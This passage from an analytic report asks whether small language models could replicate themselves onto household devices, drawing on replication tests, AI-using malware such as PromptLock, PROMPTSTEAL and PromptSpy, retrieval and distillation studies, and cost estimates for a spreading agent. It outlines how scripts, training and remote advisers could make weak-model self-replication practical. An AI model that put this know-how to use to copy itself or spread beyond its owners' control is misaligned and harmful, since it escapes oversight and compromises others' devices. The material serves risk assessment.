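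More time to think helps much less. Li tested 30 models with and without a reasoning mode and found that reasoning added an average of 2.3 points. *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, describes a similar limit. Qwen3.5-27B matched a version of GPT-5 on the company's general index, but scored −42 on its test of factual knowledge, compared with −10 for GPT-5. The test adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and ignores refusals, so −42 means that wrong answers greatly outnumbered correct ones.

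### Whether knowledge per parameter is improving

Li tested 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found no clear evidence that developers had learned to store more facts in a model of a given size. Among models of the same size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, recalled 44% of Li's facts, the same as Qwen3.5-9B two years later. By contrast, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that rewards reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month.

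The data don't rule out slow progress. The upper end of Li's estimate is about 4 points a year, roughly what a model would gain from being 1.8 times as large. Changes in how often models decline to answer could also hide an improvement, because Li scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B scored almost 5 points lower than Llama 3 8B, but it declined far more often, so it may not have known any less.

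An earlier version of Li's paper had more serious problems. *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected to the scoring method and the quality of the questions. Li then changed the scoring and removed 89 flawed questions. The dispute was mostly about using the test to estimate the undisclosed sizes of proprietary models, which is much harder than comparing models whose sizes are public.

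### Looking things up

A model can make up for missing knowledge through *retrieval*, looking things up in files or online. The harness runs each search the model writes and adds the results to the record. The files can stay on a drive, which is much cheaper than memory. Allen-Zhu and Li put English Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words. At about 6 bytes a word, that is 27 GB of plain text, which is too much for a 24 GB graphics card but takes up a small part of most PCs' drives.

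Retrieval also gives a model information that did not exist when its developer trained it, such as the instructions for newer software. An agent that runs for a long time would therefore need to look things up, however large its model. The notes that Anthropic's agents left for later copies are a simple source for this kind of lookup.

With the right training, very small models can be good at searching. *Lucy* (2025) reports that Lucy, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to search the web, correctly answered 78.3% of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. That was 19 points more than a 4-billion-parameter baseline. Jan-nano, a 4-billion-parameter model that also searches, scored 80.7%, and a version built for longer texts scored 83.2%.

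*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reports a far worse result for general-purpose models. The largest model in the main experiment was Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and was quantized to 4 bits. When given a passage that contained the answer, it correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had failed without help. The passages also caused it to miss 42% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

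Those figures probably make small models look worse than they are. Pandey required an exact match with the expected wording, and a more lenient count raises 14.6% to about 21%. The "known" questions were also ones the model had answered correctly on a single run, so almost any change to the prompt would have made it miss some of them. But the overall scores fell too. Llama 3.1 8B answered 24% of another set of questions correctly from memory but 17.5% with the best of three search methods. It was running at 16 bits, so quantization can't be the whole explanation.

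Two differences probably explain most of the contrast between the studies. Lucy's developers trained it to search, while Pandey used models with no such training. Lucy could also search the whole web, while Pandey's search covered about 2% of English Wikipedia, and its top five results included a passage with the answer only 16% of the time. An agent's designer can improve both the training and the search, so Pandey's results seem to show the effects of careless retrieval more than a limit on small models.

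Retrieval can help a model more when the model knows less. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) asked models 250 questions about fusion research. With access to the literature, Gemma 4's average score rose from 34.7 to about 49, while GPT-5.4 gained little. Gemma 4 still scored below the leading models. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) found that good retrieval brings small models close to larger ones on answers that cite sources, but that size still matters for complex reasoning.

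### Retrieval for fixing software

Troubleshooting is closer to what a self-installing agent does than answering quiz questions is. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) gave models a description of a software problem and asked them to find the part of the program responsible. In one condition the models could only search the program's text, and in the other they also had tools for looking up how its parts fit together. The table shows accuracy when the models could submit up to ten candidates.

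| Model | Text search only | With look-up tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.4% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 31.4% |

The tools nearly doubled the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model, but it still did worse than the 32-billion-parameter model without them. The tools supplied information, but finding the faulty code also takes reasoning. When the researchers replaced the tools' results with random output, it did not help and made two of the smallest models worse, which confirmed that the content of the results mattered.

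Even the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, benefited from the tools. *Toolformer* (2023) reported that models generally needed about 775 million parameters to make good use of outside tools, though smaller ones could use a Wikipedia search engine. Qwen3-0.6B is below that size, so the threshold seems to have fallen, but 7% accuracy would be of little use to an agent.

### What looking things up leaves unsolved

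An agent searches only if something prompts it to, and small models often give a wrong answer instead of declining or looking it up. On Li's level 5 questions, Qwen3.5-27B answered 17% correctly and 79% incorrectly, and declined to answer about 4%. The 2023 Claude agent made the same kind of mistake when it guessed where its program was stored, which it could easily have checked.

A model does not have to be larger to get better at recognizing what it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that larger models recall more facts but are not consistently better at recognizing gaps in their knowledge. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, the 1.7-billion-parameter LFM3 has one of the lowest hallucination rates. Of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, it answers 8% wrongly and declines or partly answers the rest. A harness could turn each refusal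 into a search. It could also require a search before every important step, though many of those searches would be unnecessary.

Retrieval also works best when the agent already understands the problem fairly well, since it has to know what to search for. An error message makes a good search query because the agent can copy it word for word. But some failures, such as an inference engine that ignores the graphics card, produce no message. The agent then has to suspect that the card is idle and know what to call the problem.

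Search results can be wrong, out of date or about a different device, and a model that knows few facts has little to check them against. This is less of a problem for installing software than for answering history questions, because the agent can try an instruction and see whether the replica responds. But the agent can't recover from every mistake. For example, a command meant for another device could stop a TV box from starting.

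Finally, whatever the agent finds has to fit in its working memory. Ten web pages of 2,000 tokens each come to 20,000 tokens, which may not fit alongside a 27-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB card. At the speeds estimated earlier, reading them would take about 13 seconds on a gaming PC and more than four and a half hours on fifteen TV boxes. Long, cluttered results also hurt small models most, according to *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?*. Summarizing each page would save space, but the summary could leave out a detail the agent later needs.

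## Reducing what the model must do with fixed scripts and specialist training

A small model can look up facts it doesn't remember. It also needs less ability if someone writes ordinary code for the predictable steps, leaving it only the unexpected ones, or trains it on records of a stronger agent doing similar work. Both methods can greatly improve results, but mostly on machines and tasks like the ones the programmer or trainer had in mind.

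### What ordinary code does without a model

Programs were spreading between computers long before language models existed. WannaCry and Mirai spread by following fixed instructions, without reasoning. A script is faster and more reliable than a model at any step its programmer foresaw. In both the Delhi shop and *CEO-Bench*, a script with no language model made more money than every model.

A model becomes useful when something happens that the programmer didn't foresee. A script written for one brand of TV box may stop on another brand because a file it needs is stored elsewhere. A model can read the error message, search for the file and carry on. Qwen3.5-9B had to solve problems like this to get a model running on eight types of hardware.

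A script can make a model much more likely to finish a long job without improving the model. As a rough illustration, suppose a job has 40 steps, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time but can't correct its mistakes. It will finish the job about 13% of the time. If code handles 35 of the steps perfectly, the model has only five left and will finish about 77% of the time.

The 77% applies only to machines that match the script's assumptions. If one machine in ten matches and the system stops on the rest, it succeeds on about 8% of all machines, which is worse than the model would do alone. Unless the model can take over when the script fails, the script in this example raises the success rate only if more than about one machine in six matches.

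### PromptLock: a 20-billion-parameter model inside a fixed program

In August 2025, the security vendor ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files and demands payment. Two days later, ESET learned that the program was a university research prototype, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. PromptLock used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, as ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first ‘AI-powered’ ransomware* reports. With 20 billion parameters, the model can run on a gaming PC.

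*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that divides the work between a model and a program written by the researchers. The program always goes through the same four stages: surveying the computer, picking out valuable files, attacking them and writing a ransom note. At each stage, it sends the model a prepared request. When the model replies with code, the program runs it, has the model check the result and requests a correction if something went wrong. The program gives the model one task at a time and never the whole plan. The researchers put the program on each test machine themselves and gave it no way to spread.

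They tested gpt-oss-20b and its 120-billion-parameter sibling on three simulated machines, each with ten sensitive files for the model to find.

| Task | 20 billion parameters | 120 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| List the user's files | 98% | 98% |
| Recognize sensitive files on a personal computer | 78% | 83% |
| Recognize them on a company server | 72% | 78% |
| Recognize them on an industrial controller | 38% | 48% |
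| Carry out the chosen action on the selected files | 90% | 96% |

Both models also had to choose among three types of attack. They made the choice the researchers considered right for the machine in every run except one, in which the smaller model chose two types.

The smaller model nearly matched one six times its size because the program controlled what it did and when. In the Delhi shop, where the same gpt-oss-20b had to decide what needed doing each day, it lost more money than an empty shop would have. The two tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but it makes sense that a small model would do better when it is given a plan.

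The fixed program helped much less on an unfamiliar type of machine. The smaller model recognized about half as many sensitive files on the industrial controller as on the personal computer. Raz and colleagues suggest that private documents are easy to recognize, while a controller's most important files may be settings whose purpose is clear only from their contents.

The program also failed to catch some of the smaller model's mistakes. In eight runs the model wrote encryption code that ran, but the code followed the specified method in only one. The larger model always followed the method. Checking that code does the right thing is much harder than checking that it runs. A small model installing a copy of itself could go wrong in the same way if the inference engine started but did not use the graphics card.

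Dividing the work into short requests also suits weak hardware, because the model doesn't have to keep a long record in memory. A complete run took about 23,000 tokens. At the speeds estimated earlier, a gaming PC would need less than ten minutes for this, even if the model wrote every token itself.

### Malware found outside the laboratory

Security companies have since found other malware that calls a language model. Much of the information comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) and its later editions. Google sells security services and makes Gemini, the model that several of these programs use. ESET reported PromptSpy, and Cisco's security team, Talos, reported ClosedQuorum.

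| Malware | Model | What the model did | Use in real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Wrote commands to collect documents and system information | Yes |
| QUIETVAULT | AI tools already on the victim's computer | Searched for passwords and similar secrets | Yes |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini | Rewrote the malware's own code | No, still experimental |
| HONESTCUE | Gemini | Wrote the code that fetches a further program | Probably still a prototype |
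| PromptSpy | Gemini | Chose where to tap on a phone's screen | Unconfirmed |
| ClosedQuorum | DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini | Chose the next action in an attack | Unconfirmed |

The malware PROMPTSTEAL is the most relevant case because a 4-bit copy of its 32-billion-parameter model would fit on a 24 GB graphics card, although the malware used a copy hosted by Hugging Face. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, and that this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The attackers had already decided what to steal. The model only turned their requests into Windows commands, which the malware ran without checking. Nobody has published how often the commands worked.

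HONESTCUE uses its model for a similarly narrow task, sending Gemini a fixed request and running the code that comes back. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) concludes that such experiments had not yet fundamentally changed the threat.

PromptSpy is a better example of what a model can add. It targets Android phones and tries to stop the owner or the system from closing it. The taps this requires differ between manufacturers, so a fixed script would fail on many phones. The malware sends Gemini a description of the screen, carries out the suggested tap and repeats this until Gemini's output indicates success. ESET describes this as a relatively minor part of the program. The rest is ordinary code that lets a person watch and control the phone remotely.

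The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) makes a stronger claim about the same malware, presenting it as part of a shift toward autonomous attacks. The model's goal is separate from the rest of the request, so the developers could give it other goals. That suggests the design could become more autonomous, but ESET saw the model pursue only one goal, and the program's main purpose is still to give a human operator control.

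The ClosedQuorum malware appears to leave more decisions to its models. It consults four of them before selecting its next action, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) reports that nobody has confirmed its use in the wild. The program's existence doesn't show that the models choose well.

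### Classifying a system that is mostly script

A program can spread widely even if its model makes no important decisions. PROMPTFLUX tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders, but ordinary code does the copying. Gemini only rewrites the program, and does so from Google's servers. Google found that the version it examined could not break into a device or network. Even if a later version spread widely, that would tell us almost nothing about whether a language model can replicate.

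An assessor should therefore separately record how far a system spreads and how much of the work its model does. An ordinary worm that spreads across networks would reach level 4 on SOCK's scale without a model.

Whether a model has replicated autonomously also depends on what reaches the new machine and how it got there. If the machine receives only a program that sends requests to a model elsewhere, the model has not replicated. If it receives the weights as well, but a script chose the machine, copied the files and started the inference engine, the model played no part in its own replication. Such a system could still be dangerous, but it would be closer to conventional malware than to an autonomous agent.

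Rerunning the test with a fixed reply in place of the model's answers would show how much the model contributes. If the system spreads about as well as before, the script accounts for the spread, but if it now fails on devices its programmer had not planned for, the model was what let it adapt to them.

By these standards, PROMPTFLUX is conventional malware with a model added. Palisade's Qwen3.6-27B is much closer to autonomous replication, because the model itself carried out every stage. The worm built by Guan and colleagues falls between them, because it relied mostly on the researchers' tools to start a copy.

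A system with little autonomy can still be dangerous, as Mirai was. The classification matters for judging what small models can do. If a heavily scripted system succeeds, that is evidence that its programmer understood the targets, but only weak evidence that the model could succeed against different ones.

### Training a small model to imitate a stronger agent

Distillation can also teach a small model to act, if researchers train it on a record of everything a stronger agent did. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, did this with encyclopedia questions and mathematics problems. The procedure has five steps:

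1. Give the stronger agent, the teacher, a task, such as a question that requires two facts from different Wikipedia articles.
2. Record its reasoning, each action it takes and the result of that action. An action might be a search or a short program.
3. Discard the recordings that end in a wrong answer.
4. Train the small model, the student, to produce the teacher's reasoning and actions at each step.
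5. Give the student the same tools and let it work on new questions.

The training makes the teacher's choices more probable. It minimizes

−Σ log *P*(reasoning and action at this step | task and all earlier steps)

where the sum runs over the steps of each recording. The results of actions count as earlier steps, but the student does not learn to predict them, because the search tool or the computer will supply them when the student works on its own.

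The teacher was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues trained the students on 1,000 questions and 2,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on eight sets of tasks, two of the same kinds as in training and six new. The table gives each model's average scores with the tools.

| Model | Same kinds of task, before training | After | New kinds of task, before training | After |
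|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3% | 34% | 2% | 18% |
| 1.5 billion | 15% | 48% | 5% | 25% |
| 3 billion | 35% | 55% | 17% | 31% |
| 7 billion | 51% | 61% | 32% | 37% |
| 32 billion (teacher) | 63% | – | 40% | – |

The training carried over to new kinds of task, though not completely. The 7-billion-parameter student reached 97% of its teacher's score on familiar kinds and 90% on new ones. The smallest student reached 54% and 44%.

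Copying actions worked better than copying reasoning alone. When Kang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on the teacher's written reasoning, without tools, its average over all eight sets fell slightly, from 29% to 28%. When they trained it on the recorded actions and gave it the tools to carry them out, its average reached 37%. Part of the benefit came from learning to write actions that the software could run. Before training, most of the smaller models often produced wrong or unreadable code.

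The students also learned habits that did not suit every problem. On one mathematics test, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 63% when reasoning in words before this training, but 60% as a trained agent. The trained agent did worse on some problems that called for analysis instead of calculation, where writing a program was the wrong approach. Smaller students also searched less often and tended to rely on the first document they found, even when it lacked the answer.

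These tasks are much easier than installing a model on an unfamiliar device. Even the new kinds of task were questions with definite answers, and the tools stayed the same. The agents could take at most five steps, while one successful installation in the Fudan tests took 32 steps.

### Small agents trained for command-line work

In 2026, several teams trained small models on work closer to system administration. They used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test in which an agent completes practical computing tasks by typing commands. The table compares some of their models with two larger general-purpose ones.

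| Model | Parameters | Specialist training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tmax | 9 billion | Mainly trial and error | 33% |
| Meta-Task, from Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 3,221 recordings | 22.5% |
| Meta-Task, from Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 3,221 recordings | 31.8% |
| Terminal-World-32B | 32 billion | About 5,700 recordings | 31.5% |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | None for this comparison | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Undisclosed | None for this comparison | 62.9% |

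In *Meta-Task*, Pan, He and colleagues (2026) had an agent invent tasks, carry them out and check them inside a real container, so that the training examples would work. *Terminal-World* (2026) reports that its model beat another of the same size trained on about 86 times as many samples. A few thousand good recordings can therefore train a model better than hundreds of thousands of weaker ones.

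Nvidia, which sells AI chips and models, also uses the method that produced the larger collection. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes how Nvidia assembled about 490,000 tasks and had DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open-weight model, solve them step by step in isolated containers.

*Tmax* (2026) relies mainly on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Its 9-billion-parameter model, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop, completed a third of a fairly demanding set of computing tasks. It did about as well as the 32-billion-parameter models trained on recordings, but the teams started from different models, so the comparison doesn't prove that trial and error is the better method.

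Recordings of failures can be useful too. *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026) kept unsuccessful attempts among its 10,680 recordings because they contained examples of finding and fixing errors, the skill most needed for installation on an unfamiliar machine. Models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters all improved, the larger ones more. The 32-billion-parameter model beat a 480-billion-parameter coding model on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

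Kang and colleagues had found the opposite, that the smallest models gained most, probably because their smallest students started close to zero and their largest was already close to its teacher. A small model can quickly learn the correct form of an action, but long computing tasks also require judgment, and a larger model probably has more of it to build on.

Retrying helps these agents less than one might expect. Terminal-World-32B completed 31.5% of tasks with one attempt and 43.8% with three. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, it would have completed 68% with three. The model evidently fails repeatedly on the same tasks. An agent on an unfamiliar device may likewise keep failing however often it tries, so estimates that treat its attempts as independent are probably too optimistic.

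None of these scores measures replication. Performance on long tasks, where mistakes can accumulate, would be a better guide. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) includes a separate benchmark for long tasks, along with a standard one and a harder one. It also gives each set of recordings the same training budget, about 36 million tokens of agent output, so that a larger set doesn't lead to better results just by providing more training.

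### How much a better harness might add

A harness can improve a small model's results without further training. Kang and colleagues' harness generated eight possible actions at each step, discarded any that caused an error and chose the one whose result was most common. This raised the average score of the trained 3-billion-parameter model from 34.4% to 36.6%. The 7-billion-parameter model, which made fewer coding errors, gained only 0.3 points.

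That method suits calculations, because running a faulty one does no lasting harm. It is riskier on a real device, where a command might delete a file or change a setting before the harness can reject it. The agent could try each command in a disposable copy of the system first, but a 4 GB TV box has little room for one.

Other harness changes have had much larger effects. Look-up tools nearly doubled a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding faulty code, as described earlier. Air and colleagues also cite a finding by AISLE, a security vendor, that small open-weight models with well-designed harnesses can match frontier models on some offensive security tasks. This may not extend to other tasks, since a good harness can make up for a particular weakness without making the model equally capable elsewhere.

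Palisade did not fine-tune its models for replication or optimize the harness or prompts for the open-weight ones. Its 33% success rate for Qwen3.6-27B therefore reflects a capable model using standard tools, and is not necessarily the most it could achieve.

Nobody knows how much higher the rate could go. The command-line studies suggest that specialist training can help a 27-billion-parameter model considerably, but many of them started from older models. Qwen3.6-27B is newer, and its developer has probably already trained it to use tools, so further training may help it less. Training on Palisade's four kinds of target might also raise the score on those targets without helping much on others.

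### The cost of specializing

The narrower the script or training, the more often it will fail on unfamiliar devices. A script can handle most devices when they are nearly identical, but so can conventional malware. Kimwolf, for example, took over TV boxes without needing a language model. A model can contribute more when devices vary a lot, but that is also where small models are most likely to fail.

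A small model is most useful between these extremes, when only one or two steps differ between devices. In PromptSpy, for example, most of the program could stay the same on every phone, and the model only had to find the right place to tap. A similar arrangement could make a weak model useful on household devices, although the result would depend more on the programmer's work than on the model.

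Specialist training may not always make a model worse at other things. Terminal-World-32B was trained only on command-line tasks, yet it matched or beat another specialist model on five other tests, including mathematics and database queries. But it would take a comparison with the original model to show whether the training improved or weakened its other skills.

A fair test would keep some kinds of device out of both the script and the training data, then measure success on those devices separately. Otherwise, a high average success rate could come almost entirely from familiar devices. The number of suitable devices matters as much to a population of copies as the success rate does. Suppose specialization tripled an agent's success rate on one-fifth of devices but made it fail on all the others. If the agent spent the same time on every device, each copy would produce only 60% as many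 new copies as before.

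## Relying on a stronger remote model for the hard steps

Scripts and training only help with problems that someone prepared for. An agent stuck on anything else could ask a stronger model running elsewhere. The small model on household hardware would do the routine work, such as running commands and moving files, and send hard questions to the remote model over the internet. The harness would then add the remote model's text answer to the local agent's record.

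Companies already combine models this way to save money. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, argues that asking which model is best matters less than asking which model needs to process each step. For a household agent, the main benefit would be the remote model's greater ability. GLM-5.2 is far too big for a gaming PC, but any device with an internet connection can send it a question.

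### What the small model still has to do

The local agent has to notice that it needs help, describe the problem well enough for the remote model to solve it, and act on the answer.

Some failures are easier to notice than others. Fronset's *When to Escalate From the Small Model* (2026), a software vendor's benchmark report, compares two models on a classification task. Qwen 3.7 Plus fails mostly by writing too little, which is visible, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 fails mostly by choosing the wrong category, which may go unnoticed. Installation errors can also go unnoticed, for example when an inference engine starts but doesn't use the graphics card.

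Describing the problem is hard because the remote model has no direct access to the device. If the agent sends an error message but leaves out the type of processor, it may get instructions that are correct for a different kind of machine. The instructions may also have many steps, and a small model can skip one or fail to adapt when a step doesn't work.

Weakness in any of these skills limits the benefit, however good the adviser is. Qwen3.5-9B failed 55% of its first-generation installations in Anthropic's tests. Suppose the adviser always knew the answer, and the model asked for help in half of the failing cases, described the problem adequately half the time and carried out the advice correctly 80% of the time. Help would then rescue 11% of attempts (55% × 50% × 50% × 80%) and raise the success rate from 45% to 56%. If the model asked in only a tenth of the failing cases, the rate would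 reach 47%, which a small experiment couldn't distinguish from no benefit.

### Sharing work on long documents

In *Minions*, Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025) paired small local models with OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer questions about long financial, medical and scientific documents. Both models received the question, but only the local one received the whole document. OpenAI charges by the token, so not sending GPT-4o the whole document saved most of the cost.

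In the Minion protocol, the local model and GPT-4o exchanged messages freely until GPT-4o gave an answer. In the MinionS protocol, GPT-4o wrote a short program that divided the work into many simple questions, each about a small piece of the document. The local model answered each question, or abstained if the piece contained nothing relevant. GPT-4o then combined the answers or started another round.

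| Local model | Accuracy alone | With Minion | Cost per question | With MinionS | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 44% | 63% | 0.8 cents | 71% | 4.2 cents |
| Llama, 3 billion | 21% | 52% | 1.0 cents | 66% | 5.2 cents |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 14% | 24% | 2.8 cents | 68% | 3.9 cents |

When GPT-4o read the documents itself, it scored 72% and cost 23 cents per question. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Minion kept 87% of GPT-4o's accuracy at about a thirtieth of the cost, and MinionS kept 98% at 18% of the cost.

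These percentages slightly overstate how much Minion and MinionS help, because the local model alone already reached 61% of GPT-4o's accuracy. Minion closed 66% of the gap between the two models, and MinionS closed 95%. At one point Narayan and colleagues describe the 87% as the share of the gap that Minion closed, but their accuracy figures don't support that.

The biggest improvement came from giving the local model simpler instructions. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen scored 24% in free conversation but 68% when GPT-4o broke the work into single steps. In another test, splitting complicated instructions into separate requests raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's performance by 56 percentage points. A remote model may therefore help a stuck agent much more by sending one step at a time than by sending one long list of instructions.

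*Minions* is good evidence that a small model can carry out work that a larger one has planned. It provides little evidence about whether a small model can call on a larger one for help, because GPT-4o had the question from the start and chose every subtask.

### Advisers for agents

Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, tested giving advice to agents during multi-step computer tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did the work and could get advice from the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro up to four times per task. Language models are poor at telling where their own reasoning has gone wrong, so a separate program called ARIA decided when to consult the stronger model.

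ARIA considers how far the work has progressed (four stages), what the latest output looks like (none yet, clean or containing an error) and whether the agent has already received advice. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible situations. On practice tasks, ARIA learned whether consulting was worthwhile in each situation by scoring every attempt as

score = success − price × number of consultations

where success is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't. When ARIA consulted the adviser, it sent the task and information about the work so far, so Gemini 3 Flash didn't have to recognize its own difficulty or write a question.

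| Type of task | Gemini 3 Flash alone | With advice | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | Cost with advice, compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 18% | 48% | 62% | 48% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 21% | 35% | 51% | 41% |
| Telephone customer service (τ²-bench) | 73% | 93% | 98% | 35% |

Advice helped in all three settings, but it closed less than half of the gap on command-line work, the setting most similar to installing a model. A wrong approach can still produce an error-free result, which ARIA can't distinguish from one produced by a correct approach.

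Choosing a model before the work begins did much worse. On the software tasks, RouteLLM, which sends each task to either the weak or the strong model at the start, succeeded 30% of the time and cost more than ARIA. Often nobody can tell that a task is hard until an agent is partway through it, especially on an unfamiliar device.

Gemini 3 Flash is a proprietary model that runs in Google's datacenters, so these results don't directly show how much a household model would gain. But it scored 21% on the command-line tasks, and some specialist small models did at least as well on the previous version of the test. The versions and harnesses differ, so this is only a hint that a small model could do the same job.

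Other studies suggest that advice works better when it concerns something the agent has done. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) trains an adviser on an agent's past failures. It reports that on a finance benchmark, the advice added 23% to the cost of each query, but the agent still cost 37% less than on its high-effort setting and scored higher. In *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025), an adviser learned more effectively on the RuleArena test when it saw a first attempt at each task, since checking an attempt is easier than giving advice without one. The extra attempt doubles the work for the model receiving the advice. That hardly matters on a gaming PC, but on fifteen TV boxes a single 40-step attempt takes about 13 hours.

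Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, reports a similar saving on a banking benchmark. The method adapted the instructions to each model and, in one configuration, sent difficult situations to a larger one, so the 7% doesn't measure the value of outside help alone. The figure also excludes developers' time, and the method requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. For installation, checking whether the replica answers requests is a fairly good test.

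### Anthropic's test of asking for help

Zhou and Freeman let Qwen3.5-9B, a household-sized model, consult Claude Opus 4.8, a frontier model, while the smaller model was setting up another model on unfamiliar hardware. *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that this did not help at all, because the small model could not formulate a useful question when it ran into a complicated fault. 爱范儿 reports the same result and explanation.

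Neither article gives a success rate, so the help may have brought a small benefit. They also don't report how often Qwen3.5-9B asked for help, or whether it sometimes failed to follow good advice. The explanation is plausible, since small models often answer wrongly when they should admit they don't know. But the result covers one small model and one adviser, which isn't enough to conclude that remote help can't work for installation.

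### Why help worked in one setting and not the other

These experiments differ mainly in which part of the system had to start the exchange. In *Minions*, the remote model decided what the local one should do. In *Ask Your Advisor*, a separate program chose when to consult and sent the record. In Anthropic's test, the 9-billion-parameter model had to recognize that it was stuck, identify the relevant information and write a question, which is the part of troubleshooting that small models do worst.

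The same difference may explain why Qwen3.5-9B benefited so much more from earlier copies' notes than from a frontier model's help, even though a model no stronger than itself had written the notes. Each new copy received the notes automatically, and they described attempts at the same kind of installation. Claude Opus 4.8 could provide far more information, but this was useful only if the small model requested the right part of it.

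The tasks also differ. A question about a financial report has fixed wording and an answer somewhere in the document. On an unfamiliar device, the important fact may be something nobody has looked at yet, such as a missing processor feature. An adviser can only suggest checking for it if the agent has described the symptoms, and document retrieval has the same limitation.

Anthropic's finding therefore seems to be about help that the small model requests. A useful follow-up would compare three conditions on the same devices: no help, help when the small model asks, and help after every failed attempt. If help after every failure raised the success rate but help on request didn't, the small model's problem would be in asking for help. If neither raised it, the small model probably couldn't carry out the advice.

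Small models may also learn when to ask a stronger model for help. SWE-Protégé (Sowietzki et al., 2026) trains a smaller software agent to recognize when it needs an expert and to act on the expert's guidance. Nobody has shown that this training carries over from repairing software to installing models on old household devices.

In the extreme case, the remote model does all the reasoning. GLM-5.2 did so in Anthropic's eight-machine test and, according to 华尔街见闻, reached seven machines even in its one incomplete trial. With a remote model in full control, a small model never has to ask for help, but GLM-5.2's success is then no evidence about the abilities of the small models it installed.

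### What one task would cost

The cost depends on how much text passes through the remote model. In September 2026, the *GLM 5.2 API Guide* from SiliconFlow, a hosting company, listed its prices as $1.40 per million input tokens, $0.26 per million for input the service has already processed and stored, and $4.40 per million output tokens. The table applies these prices to the 40-step session described earlier, in which a model writes 8,000 tokens and the harness sends 820,000. It assumes that GLM-5.2 writes 1,000 tokens per consultation.

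| How the agent uses GLM-5.2 | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four short questions | 8,000 | 4,000 | $0.03 |
| Four questions, each with 20,000 tokens of the record | 80,000 | 4,000 | $0.13 |
| Every step, with stored input | 32,000 new and 788,000 stored | 8,000 | $0.28 |
| Every step, without stored input | 820,000 | 8,000 | $1.18 |

Input accounts for 88% of the $0.28, close to the 85% that Mane gives for a typical agent session. The main uncertainty is the length of the task. If GLM-5.2 reasoned at length and produced ten times as much output, the cost would rise to about $0.60. A session with 7 million tokens of new input would cost nearly $10.

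Prices also vary between companies. Doubleword, another host, listed GLM-5.2 at $0.93 for input and $3.00 for output, which would reduce the cost of the most expensive session in the table to $0.79. It listed the newer GLM-5.3 at $1.40 and $4.40, or half that for customers willing to wait up to 24 hours.

These costs are tiny for a person, but an agent on household devices otherwise needs no money. If one attempt in three succeeded, an agent that used GLM-5.2 for every step would pay about $0.85 per new copy. At that rate, growing to 133,000 copies, which a network the size of Kimwolf could support, would cost about $113,000. Today's small models would struggle to earn the first few dollars honestly, so a person would probably have to pay.

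For very weak devices, the remote model's speed could matter as much as its ability. GLM-5.2 generates 103 tokens per second, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. It would generate the session's 8,000 tokens in about 80 seconds, while fifteen TV boxes would need almost six hours. On such hardware, the agent would have little reason to use its local model. Spreading to more boxes would then not count as replicating the model.

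### What a provider can do

A hosted model gives its provider several chances to intervene. The agent needs an account and a means of payment, and none of the models in RepliBench passed the simulated identity check. trackr.live's *GLM-5.2 Is Frontier-Adjacent and Open-Weight. Your Sandbox Config Is the Control Now*, a blog post on the model's security, lists the controls that usually come with a hosted model: software that refuses harmful requests, records of what customers send, usage limits, staff who look for abuse, and the ability to cut a customer off. The post acknowledges that none of these is perfect.

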